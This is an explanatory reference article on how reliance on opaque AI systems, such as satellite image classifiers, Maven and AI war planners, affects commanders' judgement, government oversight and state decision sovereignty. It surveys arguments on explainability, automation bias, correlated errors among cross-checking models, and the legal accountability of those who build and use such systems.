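# How reliance on AI that humans cannot explain affects state sovereignty and national security

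## What it means for a state to rely on AI it cannot explain

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search satellite images, sift intelligence, propose targets, plan operations and defend or attack computer networks. Many of these systems are neural networks, programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing out rules. Even with full access to a large network, nobody, including the engineers, can explain in detail why it produces a given output, a problem known as opacity.

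People disagree about how AI's opacity affects a state's control over its own security decisions. Some think a government that acts on advice it cannot explain has given up part of its authority. Others reply that commanders have always acted on things they could not fully explain. The argument is confused because people blame opacity for a good deal of harm that comes from bad data, haste, secrecy or dependence on a supplier.

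### A building in a satellite image

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid for a public collection of satellite images for training classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. *Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) describes more than a million images from over 200 countries, with boxes around the objects of interest. Each box has one of 63 labels, including "hospital", "educational institution", "military facility" and a label for false detections. Pritt and Chern trained a classifier on these images at the defence company Lockheed Martin (*Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning*, 2020). This work is old by 2026 standards, but its details are public, and the output looks much like what soldiers see now. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, draws yellow boxes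 around potential targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

Suppose a classifier of this kind boxes a building, and the officer at the screen reads "military facility, 0.91". What is the 0.91? In Pritt and Chern's system, the picture goes through several networks, each of which ends in a raw score $z_k$ for every label $k$. A last step turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

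$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program then averages these numbers across the networks and prints the label with the highest average. The 0.91 is a share of a fixed total, so "military facility" scored far above the other 62 labels. It does not mean that 91 of every 100 buildings with this score are military. To claim that, someone would have to check the scores against buildings whose use they already know. The program can print a label that scores only 0.40 if no other label scores higher. Pritt and Chern tried treating every answer below a threshold such as 0.5 as a false detection, and got worse results.

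The developer knows the system's track record. Pritt and Chern's classifier was right on 83% of about 53,000 validation images, but its accuracy varied widely by category: 99% for wind farms, 37% for police stations and 24% for office buildings. Christie and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both false alarms and missed cases. Their best score for military facilities was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for schools and other educational institutions and 0.46 for hospitals.

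The developer cannot say which part of this picture produced this label. Christie and colleagues also trained a model on only the data attached to each picture (the date and time, the rough location, the camera angle and the size of the box), without the images. It still scored 0.43 on military facilities, against 0.51 for a model that had only the images. When a classifier receives both, the label "military facility" might rest on a parade ground and rows of trucks, or largely on the region and the size of the box, and the officer sees the same label in either case.

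The officer has the picture, the label and the score, and perhaps some experience of how often the system has been wrong lately. The commander may get only a sentence, "assessed as military, high confidence", but knows things that never went into the classifier, such as last night's intelligence reports and the consequences of a mistake. Some relevant information is available to none of them. Buildings change their use over time, as Christie and colleagues note, and a school that has moved into an old barracks may look like a barracks from above. Even a full understanding of the network would not solve this problem. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Carroll, 2026), an essay for the Australian Defence site The Forge, describes a commander in nearly this position, who can either act on a flag that nobody can explain or hold back and perhaps miss a real threat.

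### Why nobody can read the reason off the network

A programmer could write a building classifier by hand. One rule might print "military facility" if there is a perimeter fence, more than ten vehicles stand in rows, and there is no playground. When the program misclassifies a building, the programmer can find the rule that caused the error and change it. This is rule-based ("symbolic") AI, which *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats as generally transparent. The paper allows that some small trained models are transparent too.

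A neural network comes about differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a plain account, which for the satellite classifier goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers set up layers of simple units. Each unit passes numbers on to the next layer, and every connection has a strength, called a weight.
2. A labelled picture goes in at one end as numbers, and a guess comes out at the other.
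3. If the guess is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the right label would have scored a little higher.
4. The engineers repeat this over the whole training set, which for Pritt and Chern was 363,000 images, flipped and rotated to make eight times as many.

Nobody tells the network what a barracks looks like. Its early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and its deeper layers to combinations of them, because those settings reduced its errors during training. Pritt and Chern also gave the network the number of boxes in each picture. They saw no obvious reason why this number should matter, and let training determine whether it did.

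The trained network is a very long table of weights. An engineer can look up any of them and could, in principle, redo every multiplication by hand. But no single weight stands for "fence" or "truck", and the label depends on millions of them acting together. Carroll points out that the table contains no rule of the form "if X then do Y". Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the process to growing a plant, in that people choose the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to explain. Amodei has a stake in this point because he is chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company that pursues the line of research the essay argues for. Wood and Rebera, who approach the subject from military ethics, describe large networks in much the same way.

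### Three ways of not knowing

An officer may be unable to say why the building got its label because the system is opaque in the sense above, meaning that its computation can be inspected but no one understands it. Or an explanation may exist or be obtainable, but the supplier keeps its model a trade secret or the agency classifies the test results. It may also be that everything is open, but the officer has only ninety seconds to review it and no training in statistics.

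Writers often use "opacity" for all three. Wood and Rebera, drawing on the researcher Jenna Burrell, distinguish systems that are opaque "in principle" from those that are opaque "in practice" for particular users. They add that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. The word is more useful if kept for computations that nobody understands, because the three problems have different remedies. Contracts and security clearances can deal with secrecy, and training, more staff and a slower tempo can help the overloaded officer, but none of these measures explains how the system reached its output.

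The problem is opacity if the officer still could not find the reason for the label when given the model, the training data, a year and the best engineers in the country. Otherwise, it is secrecy or a lack of time or skill. In real agencies these causes combine. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for unexplained AI inside an institution already closed to the public.

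Bad data is a separate problem from opacity, but opacity makes it harder to find. The IARPA collection has 18,750 image sequences from the United States, 540 from Iran and 371 from North Korea. A classifier trained on it could well do worse on Iranian buildings, and so could a fully transparent program built from the same data. But engineers cannot tell from a network's weights whether it relies on something peculiar to American bases, so they have to test it on images of Iranian ones, which they may not have.

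### Explaining, predicting and controlling

People who ask for AI they can understand often want to explain, predict and control what it does, but each of these is possible without the other two. Geologists can explain an earthquake after it happens, but they cannot predict the day of the next one or prevent it. Sailors relied on tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides, though predicting the tides gave them no way to control them. The owner of a badly trained dog can keep it on a short lead without knowing why it lunges or when it will do so next.

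Explainability is the degree to which an AI system can give reasons for its output that a user understands. Carroll would like a system that reports "hostile with 95% confidence" to also list what contributed, such as movement patterns or radio emissions. For the building, the reasons might be "perimeter wall, vehicles in rows". Such reasons may not reflect what the network did. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model actually computes by examining its internal activity. Amodei recounts an early success with image models, in which researchers found a unit that responded to cars and traced part of its input to units that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture.

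Predictability is how well people can forecast a system's behaviour in situations where nobody has tested it. A long test record helps people forecast how a system will handle similar pictures, even if they can't explain its behaviour. The record is less reliable for a new region, or when an enemy starts painting decoy trucks on tarpaulins. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are even harder to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes their behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

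A state can control an AI system to some extent without understanding it. For example, a separate program that blocks every recommendation within 500 metres of a listed hospital works even if nobody understands the classifier, as long as the list is correct.

### The person between the output and the act

Most of the military systems at issue are decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives as examples Maven in the United States, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva in Ukraine. Maven alone had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Maven began as an intelligence tool and is spreading into planning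 work such as force disposition, modelling and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

In cyber operations, a US task force began work in spring 2026 on bringing commercial models onto the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Army Cyber Command is building AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for both defence and attack. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports an October speech in which its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all of their work still had a human in the loop. He also said that his staff keep reviewing which tasks the agents may do alone. Documents reported in Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) show the military seeking autonomous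 agents that can hack adversaries.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before the system or its users carry it out. The value of that approval depends on what the person is shown. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano 2026), written for the US National Defense University, describes a gradual change in the person's role. At first the software only gathers data and makes recommendations. Later it also filters and ranks the options before anyone sees them, and the human goes from decision-maker to supervisor without losing any formal authority. The commander in the example decides on the buildings that the classifier has marked with boxes, but may never consider the ones it passed over.

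The person can also rely on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have seen that. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates errors of omission, where the officer overlooks a real base because no box appeared, from errors of commission, where the officer approves the box despite a playground in plain view. Automation bias can also occur without an opaque network. In one of the paper's cases, the UK Post Office prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on data from a faulty accounting system that used no AI, and its managers found mass theft easier to believe in than a software fault.

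Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice when it is right or trust it less than equally good human advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew, under extreme stress, rejected a correct identification by the ship's AEGIS combat system. An officer who cannot see the reasons for a label has less basis for judging when to trust it, so opacity could plausibly lead people to trust a system too much or too little.

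### Sovereignty, and a test of control

In international law, sovereignty usually refers to a state's supreme authority over its territory and its independence from other states. The sense that matters here is narrower: a state's final authority over its own decisions. Where AI shapes those decisions, the matching term is decision sovereignty. A minister's signature on the order is thin evidence of it, since people can sign what they had no means of judging. The following test is this reference's own and comes from no treaty or statute. A state controls a decision if its officials can

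1. set the aim,
2. foresee how the system will behave,
3. detect an error in time, and
4. override or replace the system.

Explanation is not one of the four items on the list, but it matters to the extent that it helps with them. How much it helps is an empirical question.

Before the building could be labelled a "military facility", someone had to decide what that term means. Christie and colleagues drew their categories from sources that included a public map's list of features and a NATO dictionary, and 642 online workers helped to check and mark the examples. None of them was deciding what a commander may lawfully attack. If a state treats the label as meaning "target", it lets other people set part of its aim.

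When officials cannot explain how an AI system works, the main harm is that they are less able to predict what it will do. They have only test results to rely on, and few tests cover wartime conditions.

People detect an AI system's errors less by understanding its network than by checking its output against other evidence. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The operator never learns why the system went wrong and does not need to. The officer with the satellite picture would find it harder to check for an error, because the building's roof hides what goes on inside. The officer would need a drone, an informant or a few more days of watching.

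The commander can override the classifier by refusing any box it draws. Replacing the classifier is up to the ministry, which needs another supplier, its own copy of the model, or enough analysts who still know how to do the work by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, ExecutiveGov reported. If those systems are gone, the department has nothing else to switch to, even though a commander can still refuse individual recommendations.

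## Arguments over whether commanders need explanations

A commander can refuse any AI recommendation, but refusing a good one could lose a battle. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that commanders will soon receive plans that they cannot understand but that are too risky to reject. Hill holds a chair in management at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at Cyber Command. They compare such plans to General Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, when Grant marched deep into enemy territory without a protected supply line. His subordinate, General William Sherman, predicted defeat but followed orders, and Grant captured the city.

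Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In some complex kinds of operation, AI will produce better strategies than people can, because it can find patterns in far more data and learn by playing against itself.
2. The more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to see why it should work.
3. Nobody can check an AI system's explanation of such a strategy at the speed of war, and the explanation may be a plausible story with little connection to the computation.
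4. So a commander must either act on advice they do not understand or risk losing to an enemy who does.

### From board games to war

Hill and Blair take their examples of AI's originality from games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Simpson recounts how the program's 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators. Fan Hui, a European champion who was judging the match, said that humans never play this move because it is bad. Commentators later suggested that the move won the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI planning systems to show it too.

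In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules stay fixed and every game has a winner. A program can therefore learn by playing itself, as a later version of AlphaGo did 4.9 million times. A military program cannot get that much practice from real wars, so it has to train in a simulator, where it may learn tricks that work only there. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few models of combat, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The paper adds that some uncertainty about an enemy's choices will remain however much data a system has, as it does in rock, paper, scissors.

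The comparison with games still has some merit. AI has beaten professionals at Dota 2, a team battle game that hides information from the players, so incomplete information alone does not prevent AI from succeeding. But war has no reliable way to score a plan before anyone carries it out, and someone has to define winning. Simpson points out that AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one, because its designers had it maximise only the chance of winning. An AI that plans campaigns likewise needs settings for how to weigh casualties, time and the risk of a wider war. A plan could look baffling simply because those settings differ from what the commander wants.

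The US Air Force has tested AI planners on smaller problems. In one experiment, software produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes better results from the next experiment. AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The team also saw no hallucinations (invented facts), Breaking Defense (2026) reported. This is good evidence that AI can do tactical planning quickly and well, although it compares the best tool with typical people. It is little evidence of skill at strategy, since a viable plan may still fail against an enemy who anticipates it.

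### Surprise, opacity and speed

Hill and Blair expect the most original plans to be the least comprehensible. Yet Fan Hui could explain afterwards that Move 37 made all the earlier stones work together. Sherman understood Grant's plan and thought it was reckless. Even a fully transparent program can produce results that baffle people. A simple program can compute chess endgame tables by working backwards from checkmate, yet the tables contain wins hundreds of moves long that grandmasters struggle to understand. But an opaque network may give ordinary advice, such as that a building with a parade ground is a military facility.

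A system's track record is, however, less useful for judging surprising recommendations. Simpson notes that a commander who receives a plan that breaks the usual rules can judge it only by the system's general reliability. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 95 are sound. If 90 are routine and all of those are sound, then half of the ten surprising ones are wrong. A commander who relies on the 95% figure will greatly overestimate the reliability of the surprising plans, which are the hardest to judge.

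Hill and Blair are right that an explanation can give false comfort. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes two heatmaps that highlight which parts of a dog photograph mattered to an image classifier. The heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" looks very similar to the one for "transverse flute". Language models give their reasons in fluent prose, which may be no more faithful to the model's computation than these heatmaps are.

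But an incomplete explanation can help if it points to something people can check. Simpson imagines a system that recommends sending a tank where infantry would normally go, because its intelligence suggests that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be nearby. If the software displays that assumption, the staff can send a drone to look, without needing to know how the network arrived at the plan.

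How much time commanders have to check AI advice depends on the decision. Simpson also imagines a ship's defences that must hit 1,000 targets within five seconds while an operator holds down a button, which leaves no time to check anything. But Hill and Blair are writing about operational and strategic decisions, and the Vicksburg campaign took months. They cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question AI advice. Slowing down is a mistake only if there is no time for it, and an enemy who acts quickly on bad advice gains nothing from the speed. A commander with a few days can have the staff look for flaws in the plan, try part of it or hold back a reserve.

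### Trusting systems that agree

Hill and Blair propose cross-checking as a substitute for explanation. Several independently developed systems would work on the same problem. If their answers agree, the recommendation goes to the commander. If they differ, a person investigates. The idea comes from artillery, where crews fire only when independently calculated solutions match within a tolerance, and then correct their aim by watching where the shells land.

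The value of agreement depends on whether the systems make their errors independently. As an illustration, suppose three systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is military, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases and all three are right in 72.9%. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is

$$\frac{0.1^3}{0.1^3+0.9^3}\approx 0.14\%$$

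Now suppose that in 5% of cases something fools all three at once, perhaps a good decoy. Each system is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so in the other 95% of cases each must err independently at a rate $q$ that satisfies $0.05+0.95q=0.10$, which gives $q\approx 0.053$. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong becomes

$$\frac{0.05+0.95q^3}{0.05+0.95q^3+0.95(1-q)^3}\approx 5.8\%$$

That is about 40 times higher. The systems would also agree more often, in 86% of cases instead of 73%, so anyone who judged them by agreement would prefer the worse set. The only way to find the shared errors is to check the systems' answers on cases where people already know the truth.

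### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have made that comparison for language models, and the errors overlap a great deal. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT, Claude and Grok models 400 pairs of responses and had them pick the better response in each pair. The models were 91–93% accurate. When one of them erred, another also erred 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected from independent errors. (In the decoy illustration, the figure is 53%.) To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues convert $n$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

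$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56}\approx 1.4$$

Buying from different companies does not solve the problem. In the same study, errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's models (0.40). Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

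*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where chance would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend among 130 models. Two of the 71 models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection but gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, so a ministry that bought them to check each other would have gained almost nothing.

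Adding more models has limited value as well. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for models that are each right with probability $\alpha$. If the hidden influences on their answers have correlation $\rho$, then the error rate of a majority vote approaches

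$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\rho=0.5$, the vote is still wrong 3.5% of the time, however many models take part.

The best evidence for consensus comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Liu had four models from different developers solve problems separately and measured how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from a US mathematics competition, but it happened on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions from a broad test with up to ten options. Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer on a mathematics problem, where wrong answers can be many different numbers, than on a yes-or-no question, where only one wrong answer is possible. Identifying a target is often a yes-or-no question.

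None of these studies used satellite images or war plans, so the figures for military systems could be higher or lower. But there are two reasons to expect some overlap. Classifiers trained on the IARPA collection would all have learned from the same few Iranian sites, and an enemy who knew about the cross-check would look for decoys that fool every system.

The artillery comparison has the same weakness. Two crews who use the same firing tables will catch each other's mistakes in using them, but not an error in the tables themselves. Gunners also see where the shell lands, whereas commanders whose AI systems disagree cannot tell from the disagreement alone which system is right.

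Cross-checking also works poorly for the plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep. If one of three systems proposes a march like Grant's and the other two recommend guarding the supply line, the disagreement goes to a person who, by Hill and Blair's own account, may be unable to judge the unusual plan. Their method is better at catching a single system's mistakes in routine work than at recognising when one system has found a brilliant plan.

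### Wood's case against requiring explanations

Wood, a philosopher, also thinks that commanders can often do without explanations, but emphasizes training. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows simple rules, and the soldiers who fire it need to know when it does and does not work. Wood would apply the same standard to opaque systems. People should be able to predict what a system will do in a given situation, even if they cannot know which situations will arise.

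Wood accepts that explanations help engineers design systems and find faults, but argues that in combat a short explanation will leave out factors that mattered and a full one will take too long to read. Either may lead a poorly trained operator to believe they can handle an unfamiliar system. Officials may also settle for meeting an explainability requirement and neglect training.

Wood's model for working with AI is the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot inspect the dog's mind, but learns when it will behave and can predict it better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood recognises six kinds of sniffing in his family's dog and doubts that a written description would help a stranger tell them apart. His example of bad teamwork is the USS Vincennes. He blames overconfidence in the ship's system and a poor interface, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin blame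 the crew's distrust of the system, but none of them blames a computation that nobody could explain.

Dog handlers learn when to trust a dog by working with the same animal and getting quick feedback, and military AI may offer neither stability nor quick feedback. If developers retrain a model every few weeks, its users have to keep relearning how it behaves. Maven also has far too many users for all of them to be dedicated handlers. The owner of a dog that signals food in the grass soon finds out whether the dog was right, but an officer who approves an AI's label of a building as a barracks may never find out whether the label was correct.

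In their 2026 paper, Wood and Rebera are more cautious, and their default is not to use an opaque system. They treat judgement as a limited supply that fatigue and stress use up. They argue that a commander should hand a task to an opaque system only if the commander would otherwise run out of judgement before making the critical decisions, and if no transparent system or subordinate can take on the work. They also say superiors should keep such systems away from officers who lack the character or experience to use them.

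Wood and Rebera expect people to lose fewer skills because they would still do most of the work themselves, but admit that an officer who always delegates the same task first may lose that skill. A harder problem is that the rule depends on exhausted people noticing how exhausted they are. The rule also reserves the system for emergencies, so officers would need a lot of peacetime practice to get to know it as a handler would.

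### People are opaque too

Wood remarks that "humans are opaque" too, which raises the question of why software should have to meet a higher standard. Commanders rely on experienced colleagues who cannot put a hunch into words, and on secret informants whose motives nobody can inspect. Intelligence services deal with informants partly by grading the source's reliability separately from the credibility of each report.

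One response is that a commander can question people. Sherman could ask Grant how the army would eat. People often misdescribe their own reasoning, but their answers can still reveal facts that others can check. Language models also answer questions, so people have the advantage only if their answers are more reliable.

Human errors are also more familiar than AI errors. Officers know what fear and tiredness do to judgement and can plan for it, but few would think to guard against a classifier that finds evidence of a flute in a picture of a dog. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, adds that people can usually identify a human mistake and learn from it, whereas they may not find out what went wrong in an AI system in time, or at all. Engineers can retrain the system, but without an explanation they need new tests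 to see whether they have removed the fault. A model's blind spot also has wider effects than an officer's, because it affects every headquarters that uses the model rather than just one.

Armies can also punish people, and the prospect of punishment encourages care. Simpson thinks AI advice will shift responsibility from commanders to those who authorise and regulate the system. A commander who uses it as directed would escape blame for a bad result and deserve no praise for a good one. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro argues for holding engineers, buyers and users accountable to different degrees, since military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence. This would leave people to punish, but some of them would have done their part years before the attack.

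Santoro also doubts that people are better at handling the unexpected. If a situation is so new that a model trained on extensive data fails, Santoro sees little reason to expect one operator under extreme pressure to do better. Sometimes the operator would also fail, but a person can notice that a situation is strange and wait. The satellite classifier labels every input unless engineers add a separate check for unfamiliar ones.

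### Whether unexplained advice taints a decision

Boothby leans towards the view that a human decision is not "tainted" when it relies on output that nobody can explain. The state has to determine whether the weapons and systems it acquires are lawful. Commanders may then assume that the systems issued to them comply with the law, provided they follow the instructions for use. Boothby expects states to demand more trustworthiness as the stakes rise, perhaps up to absolute confidence for a decision to use nuclear weapons.

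This leaves the state's weapon reviewers to decide whether good test results are enough. Boothby worries about a system that reaches right answers for wrong reasons and later applies the same logic with disastrous results. A classifier that relied on the region and the size of the box would be an example. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the faults that could make a system perform badly, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete for an opaque system. A review also covers only the intended circumstances of use, and a change in those circumstances calls for new legal advice.

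Commanders have their own duty to check targets, even when the defence ministry has approved the classifier. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An officer who can see a playground in the image therefore cannot disregard it.

### What testing would have to prove

Simpson argues that commanders have a duty to follow AI advice that their military knows to be better, even if nobody can explain it. A patient may choose a less effective treatment because they can understand the reasons for it, since the patient bears the risk, but a commander who chose worse advice for the same reason would be imposing the risk on soldiers who have to obey.

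Whether commanders need explanations depends largely on how the military could know that the AI's advice is better. Simpson concedes that training cannot reproduce the actual enemy, who keeps adapting. Probasco and colleagues give the civilian example of models that predicted shopping and traffic but began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An enemy would also try to deceive a military model, which nobody was doing to the civilian ones.

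People who want to replace explanation with testing have to show that a system still performs well when an opponent tries to fool it. One way would be to freeze the system, give an opposing team several weeks to study it and devise decoys and new tactics, and then compare its performance with that of human staff who face the same tricks. The testers would have to score surprising recommendations separately from routine ones. A drop in the system's score would not be enough to justify requiring explanations, because the human staff may do worse too. Supporters of that requirement also need evidence that explanations help people catch the errors these tricks cause sooner than they would by checking the output against drones, informants and other sources.

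## Arguments over whether opacity weakens a state's authority

The commander with the unexplained plan answers to ministers, who must defend a policy to the legislature and to allies, and change it when it fails. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, wrote from 2018 on about societies that act on conclusions they cannot explain. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks later asked how this affects the people who are supposed to check a government's secret work.

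### Kissinger's worry

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger (2018) feared that AI would reach its goals without being able to explain its conclusions, and that people would lose the ability to interpret their own world. He developed the idea with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of computing at MIT, in a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*. It describes a gap between knowledge and understanding. People trusted Enlightenment science because others could repeat and test each step, but nobody can retrace the steps behind a language model's answer. The essay asks whether people will learn "to challenge rather than obey".

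Applied to a government, the worry goes roughly like this:

1. A cabinet adopts a policy because a model recommends it, and nobody can retrace why the model did so.
2. When the legislature asks for reasons, ministers can cite the model's track record or supply a rationale of their own, but they do not know what produced the recommendation.
3. When the policy goes badly, they cannot tell which assumption failed, so they do not know what to change.
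4. They ask the model again, and in time the model is setting the policy.

The essays pose many of their points as questions and never lay the argument out this way. In 2018, Kissinger admitted that he lacked technical competence. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021), which he wrote with two co-authors, asks whether a commander should heed an AI recommendation that would cause casualties, and leaves the question open.

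The fullest argument in *The Metamorphosis* (*The Atlantic*, 2019) is about arms control, which required each side to disclose what it had. If a state's advantage lies in tactics that its AI developed in secret, disclosing them would destroy the advantage, so the state has a reason not to negotiate. This is a good argument, but it is mostly about secrecy, since a state could just as well hide a program that humans fully understood. Opacity adds a further difficulty, because a state could hand over its model and still be unable to tell its rival what the model would do in a crisis.

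Other claims are made without support. Kissinger wrote in 2018 that AI "establishes its own objectives", but a year later he and his two co-authors wrote that it has no independently developed goals. They also call the AI revolution unstoppable without showing why. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review of their 2021 book in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises this determinism and says the book avoids the debate over how to validate results that nobody can replicate. The book proposes licensing AI systems that prove proficient. The review objects by citing Volkswagen, whose cars met emissions limits in test mode and exceeded them on the road.

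On the four-part test of control, the third step of the worry matters most. Ministers can see that sanctions are failing without knowing how a model arrived at them, but to repair the policy they need to know whether the forecast of oil prices or the forecast of an ally's behaviour was wrong. They could check the system's assumptions if it listed them, as the one in Simpson's tank example does. Researchers could study this by giving two staffs the same recommendation, listing its assumptions for only one staff, and then making one of the assumptions false midway through the exercise. If both staffs corrected course equally fast, the claim that unexplained advice makes policy hard to revise would have little support.

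### The double black box

Deeks notes that US security agencies do much of their work in secret. The public cannot check that work, so it relies on a few people who can see some of it. Deeks describes their task in Just Security and in a 2025 book, which the Miller Center excerpted as *Losing public law values*.

Government lawyers who check whether an operation is legal can ask an official which facts mattered and how the official read the statute, but they cannot question a neural network this way. They also may not know whether a contractor trained it on data that the government should have had a warrant to collect. Judges seldom hear such cases and usually defer to the executive, so they depend on what these lawyers tell them.

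Congressional committees have long struggled to check whether secret, technically complex programmes work. An opaque model makes it even harder for them to judge the advice behind a policy.

Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, are among those who try to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Secrecy can already hide whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried out a drone strike. With AI, the fault might also lie with whoever gathered the data, trained the model or bought it. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

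Allies usually know something about the tools the United States is developing, and can refuse to cooperate if they object. But they can hardly object to the reasons for a system's output if the Americans do not know those reasons either.

Opacity causes only the part of this harm that would remain if a lawyer had full access and plenty of time. Such a lawyer could learn where the data came from if the contractor handed over its records. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed officials who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts", and those officials need training. Deeks also recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood the National Security Agency's surveillance tools, which did not involve AI, and misdescribed them to the court that oversees them.

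Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework law for high-risk security AI, modelled on the covert action statute, or at least require reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations. Deeks also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent expert staff, and an interagency review of high-risk tools, like the one Presidents Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings. Lawyers would work with the engineers early, when it is still possible to choose the data and the limits. Foreign allies, local governments and technology companies would act as further checks.

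These measures would show more people test results and error reports, including some who can stop a programme, although they would not reveal why a model recommended something. They would help the state set its aims, notice errors and override a system, but would improve foresight only if the overseers insisted on better tests.

An agency could test whether AI makes oversight harder than secrecy alone does. It could give inspectors with security clearances old case files containing known errors, half made by human analysts and half by models. If the inspectors found the models' errors as often as the analysts', the opacity of AI would be adding little to the difficulty that secrecy already creates.

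### Six things a state can keep or lose

Deeks counts technology companies among the possible checks on a government. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat a company's power over its model as a threat to the state. Their paper responds to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. They define decision sovereignty as authority over six elements of a decision that AI supports:

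- **Policy:** which outputs may inform which actions. For example, a "military facility" label may justify a drone flight but not an attack.
- **Routing:** which model or person handles each task, and who takes over if one fails.
- **Version:** when to update a model, freeze it, go back to an earlier version or replace it.
- **Constraint:** what the system refuses to do, and which cases it must pass to someone senior.
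- **Audit:** the records that let people review what happened.
- **Action:** who gives final approval.

A human in the loop secures only the last of these. Suppose a supplier's model ranks 1,000 buildings and shows an officer the top 20. The officer studies each one and approves 15. Overnight the supplier updates the model, the ranking changes, and the next day the officer approves 15 different buildings with equal care. A person approved every target on both days, but the update determined which buildings that person considered. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast raised the same problem for nuclear weapons, asking what a human in the loop means if all of the human's information comes from AI.

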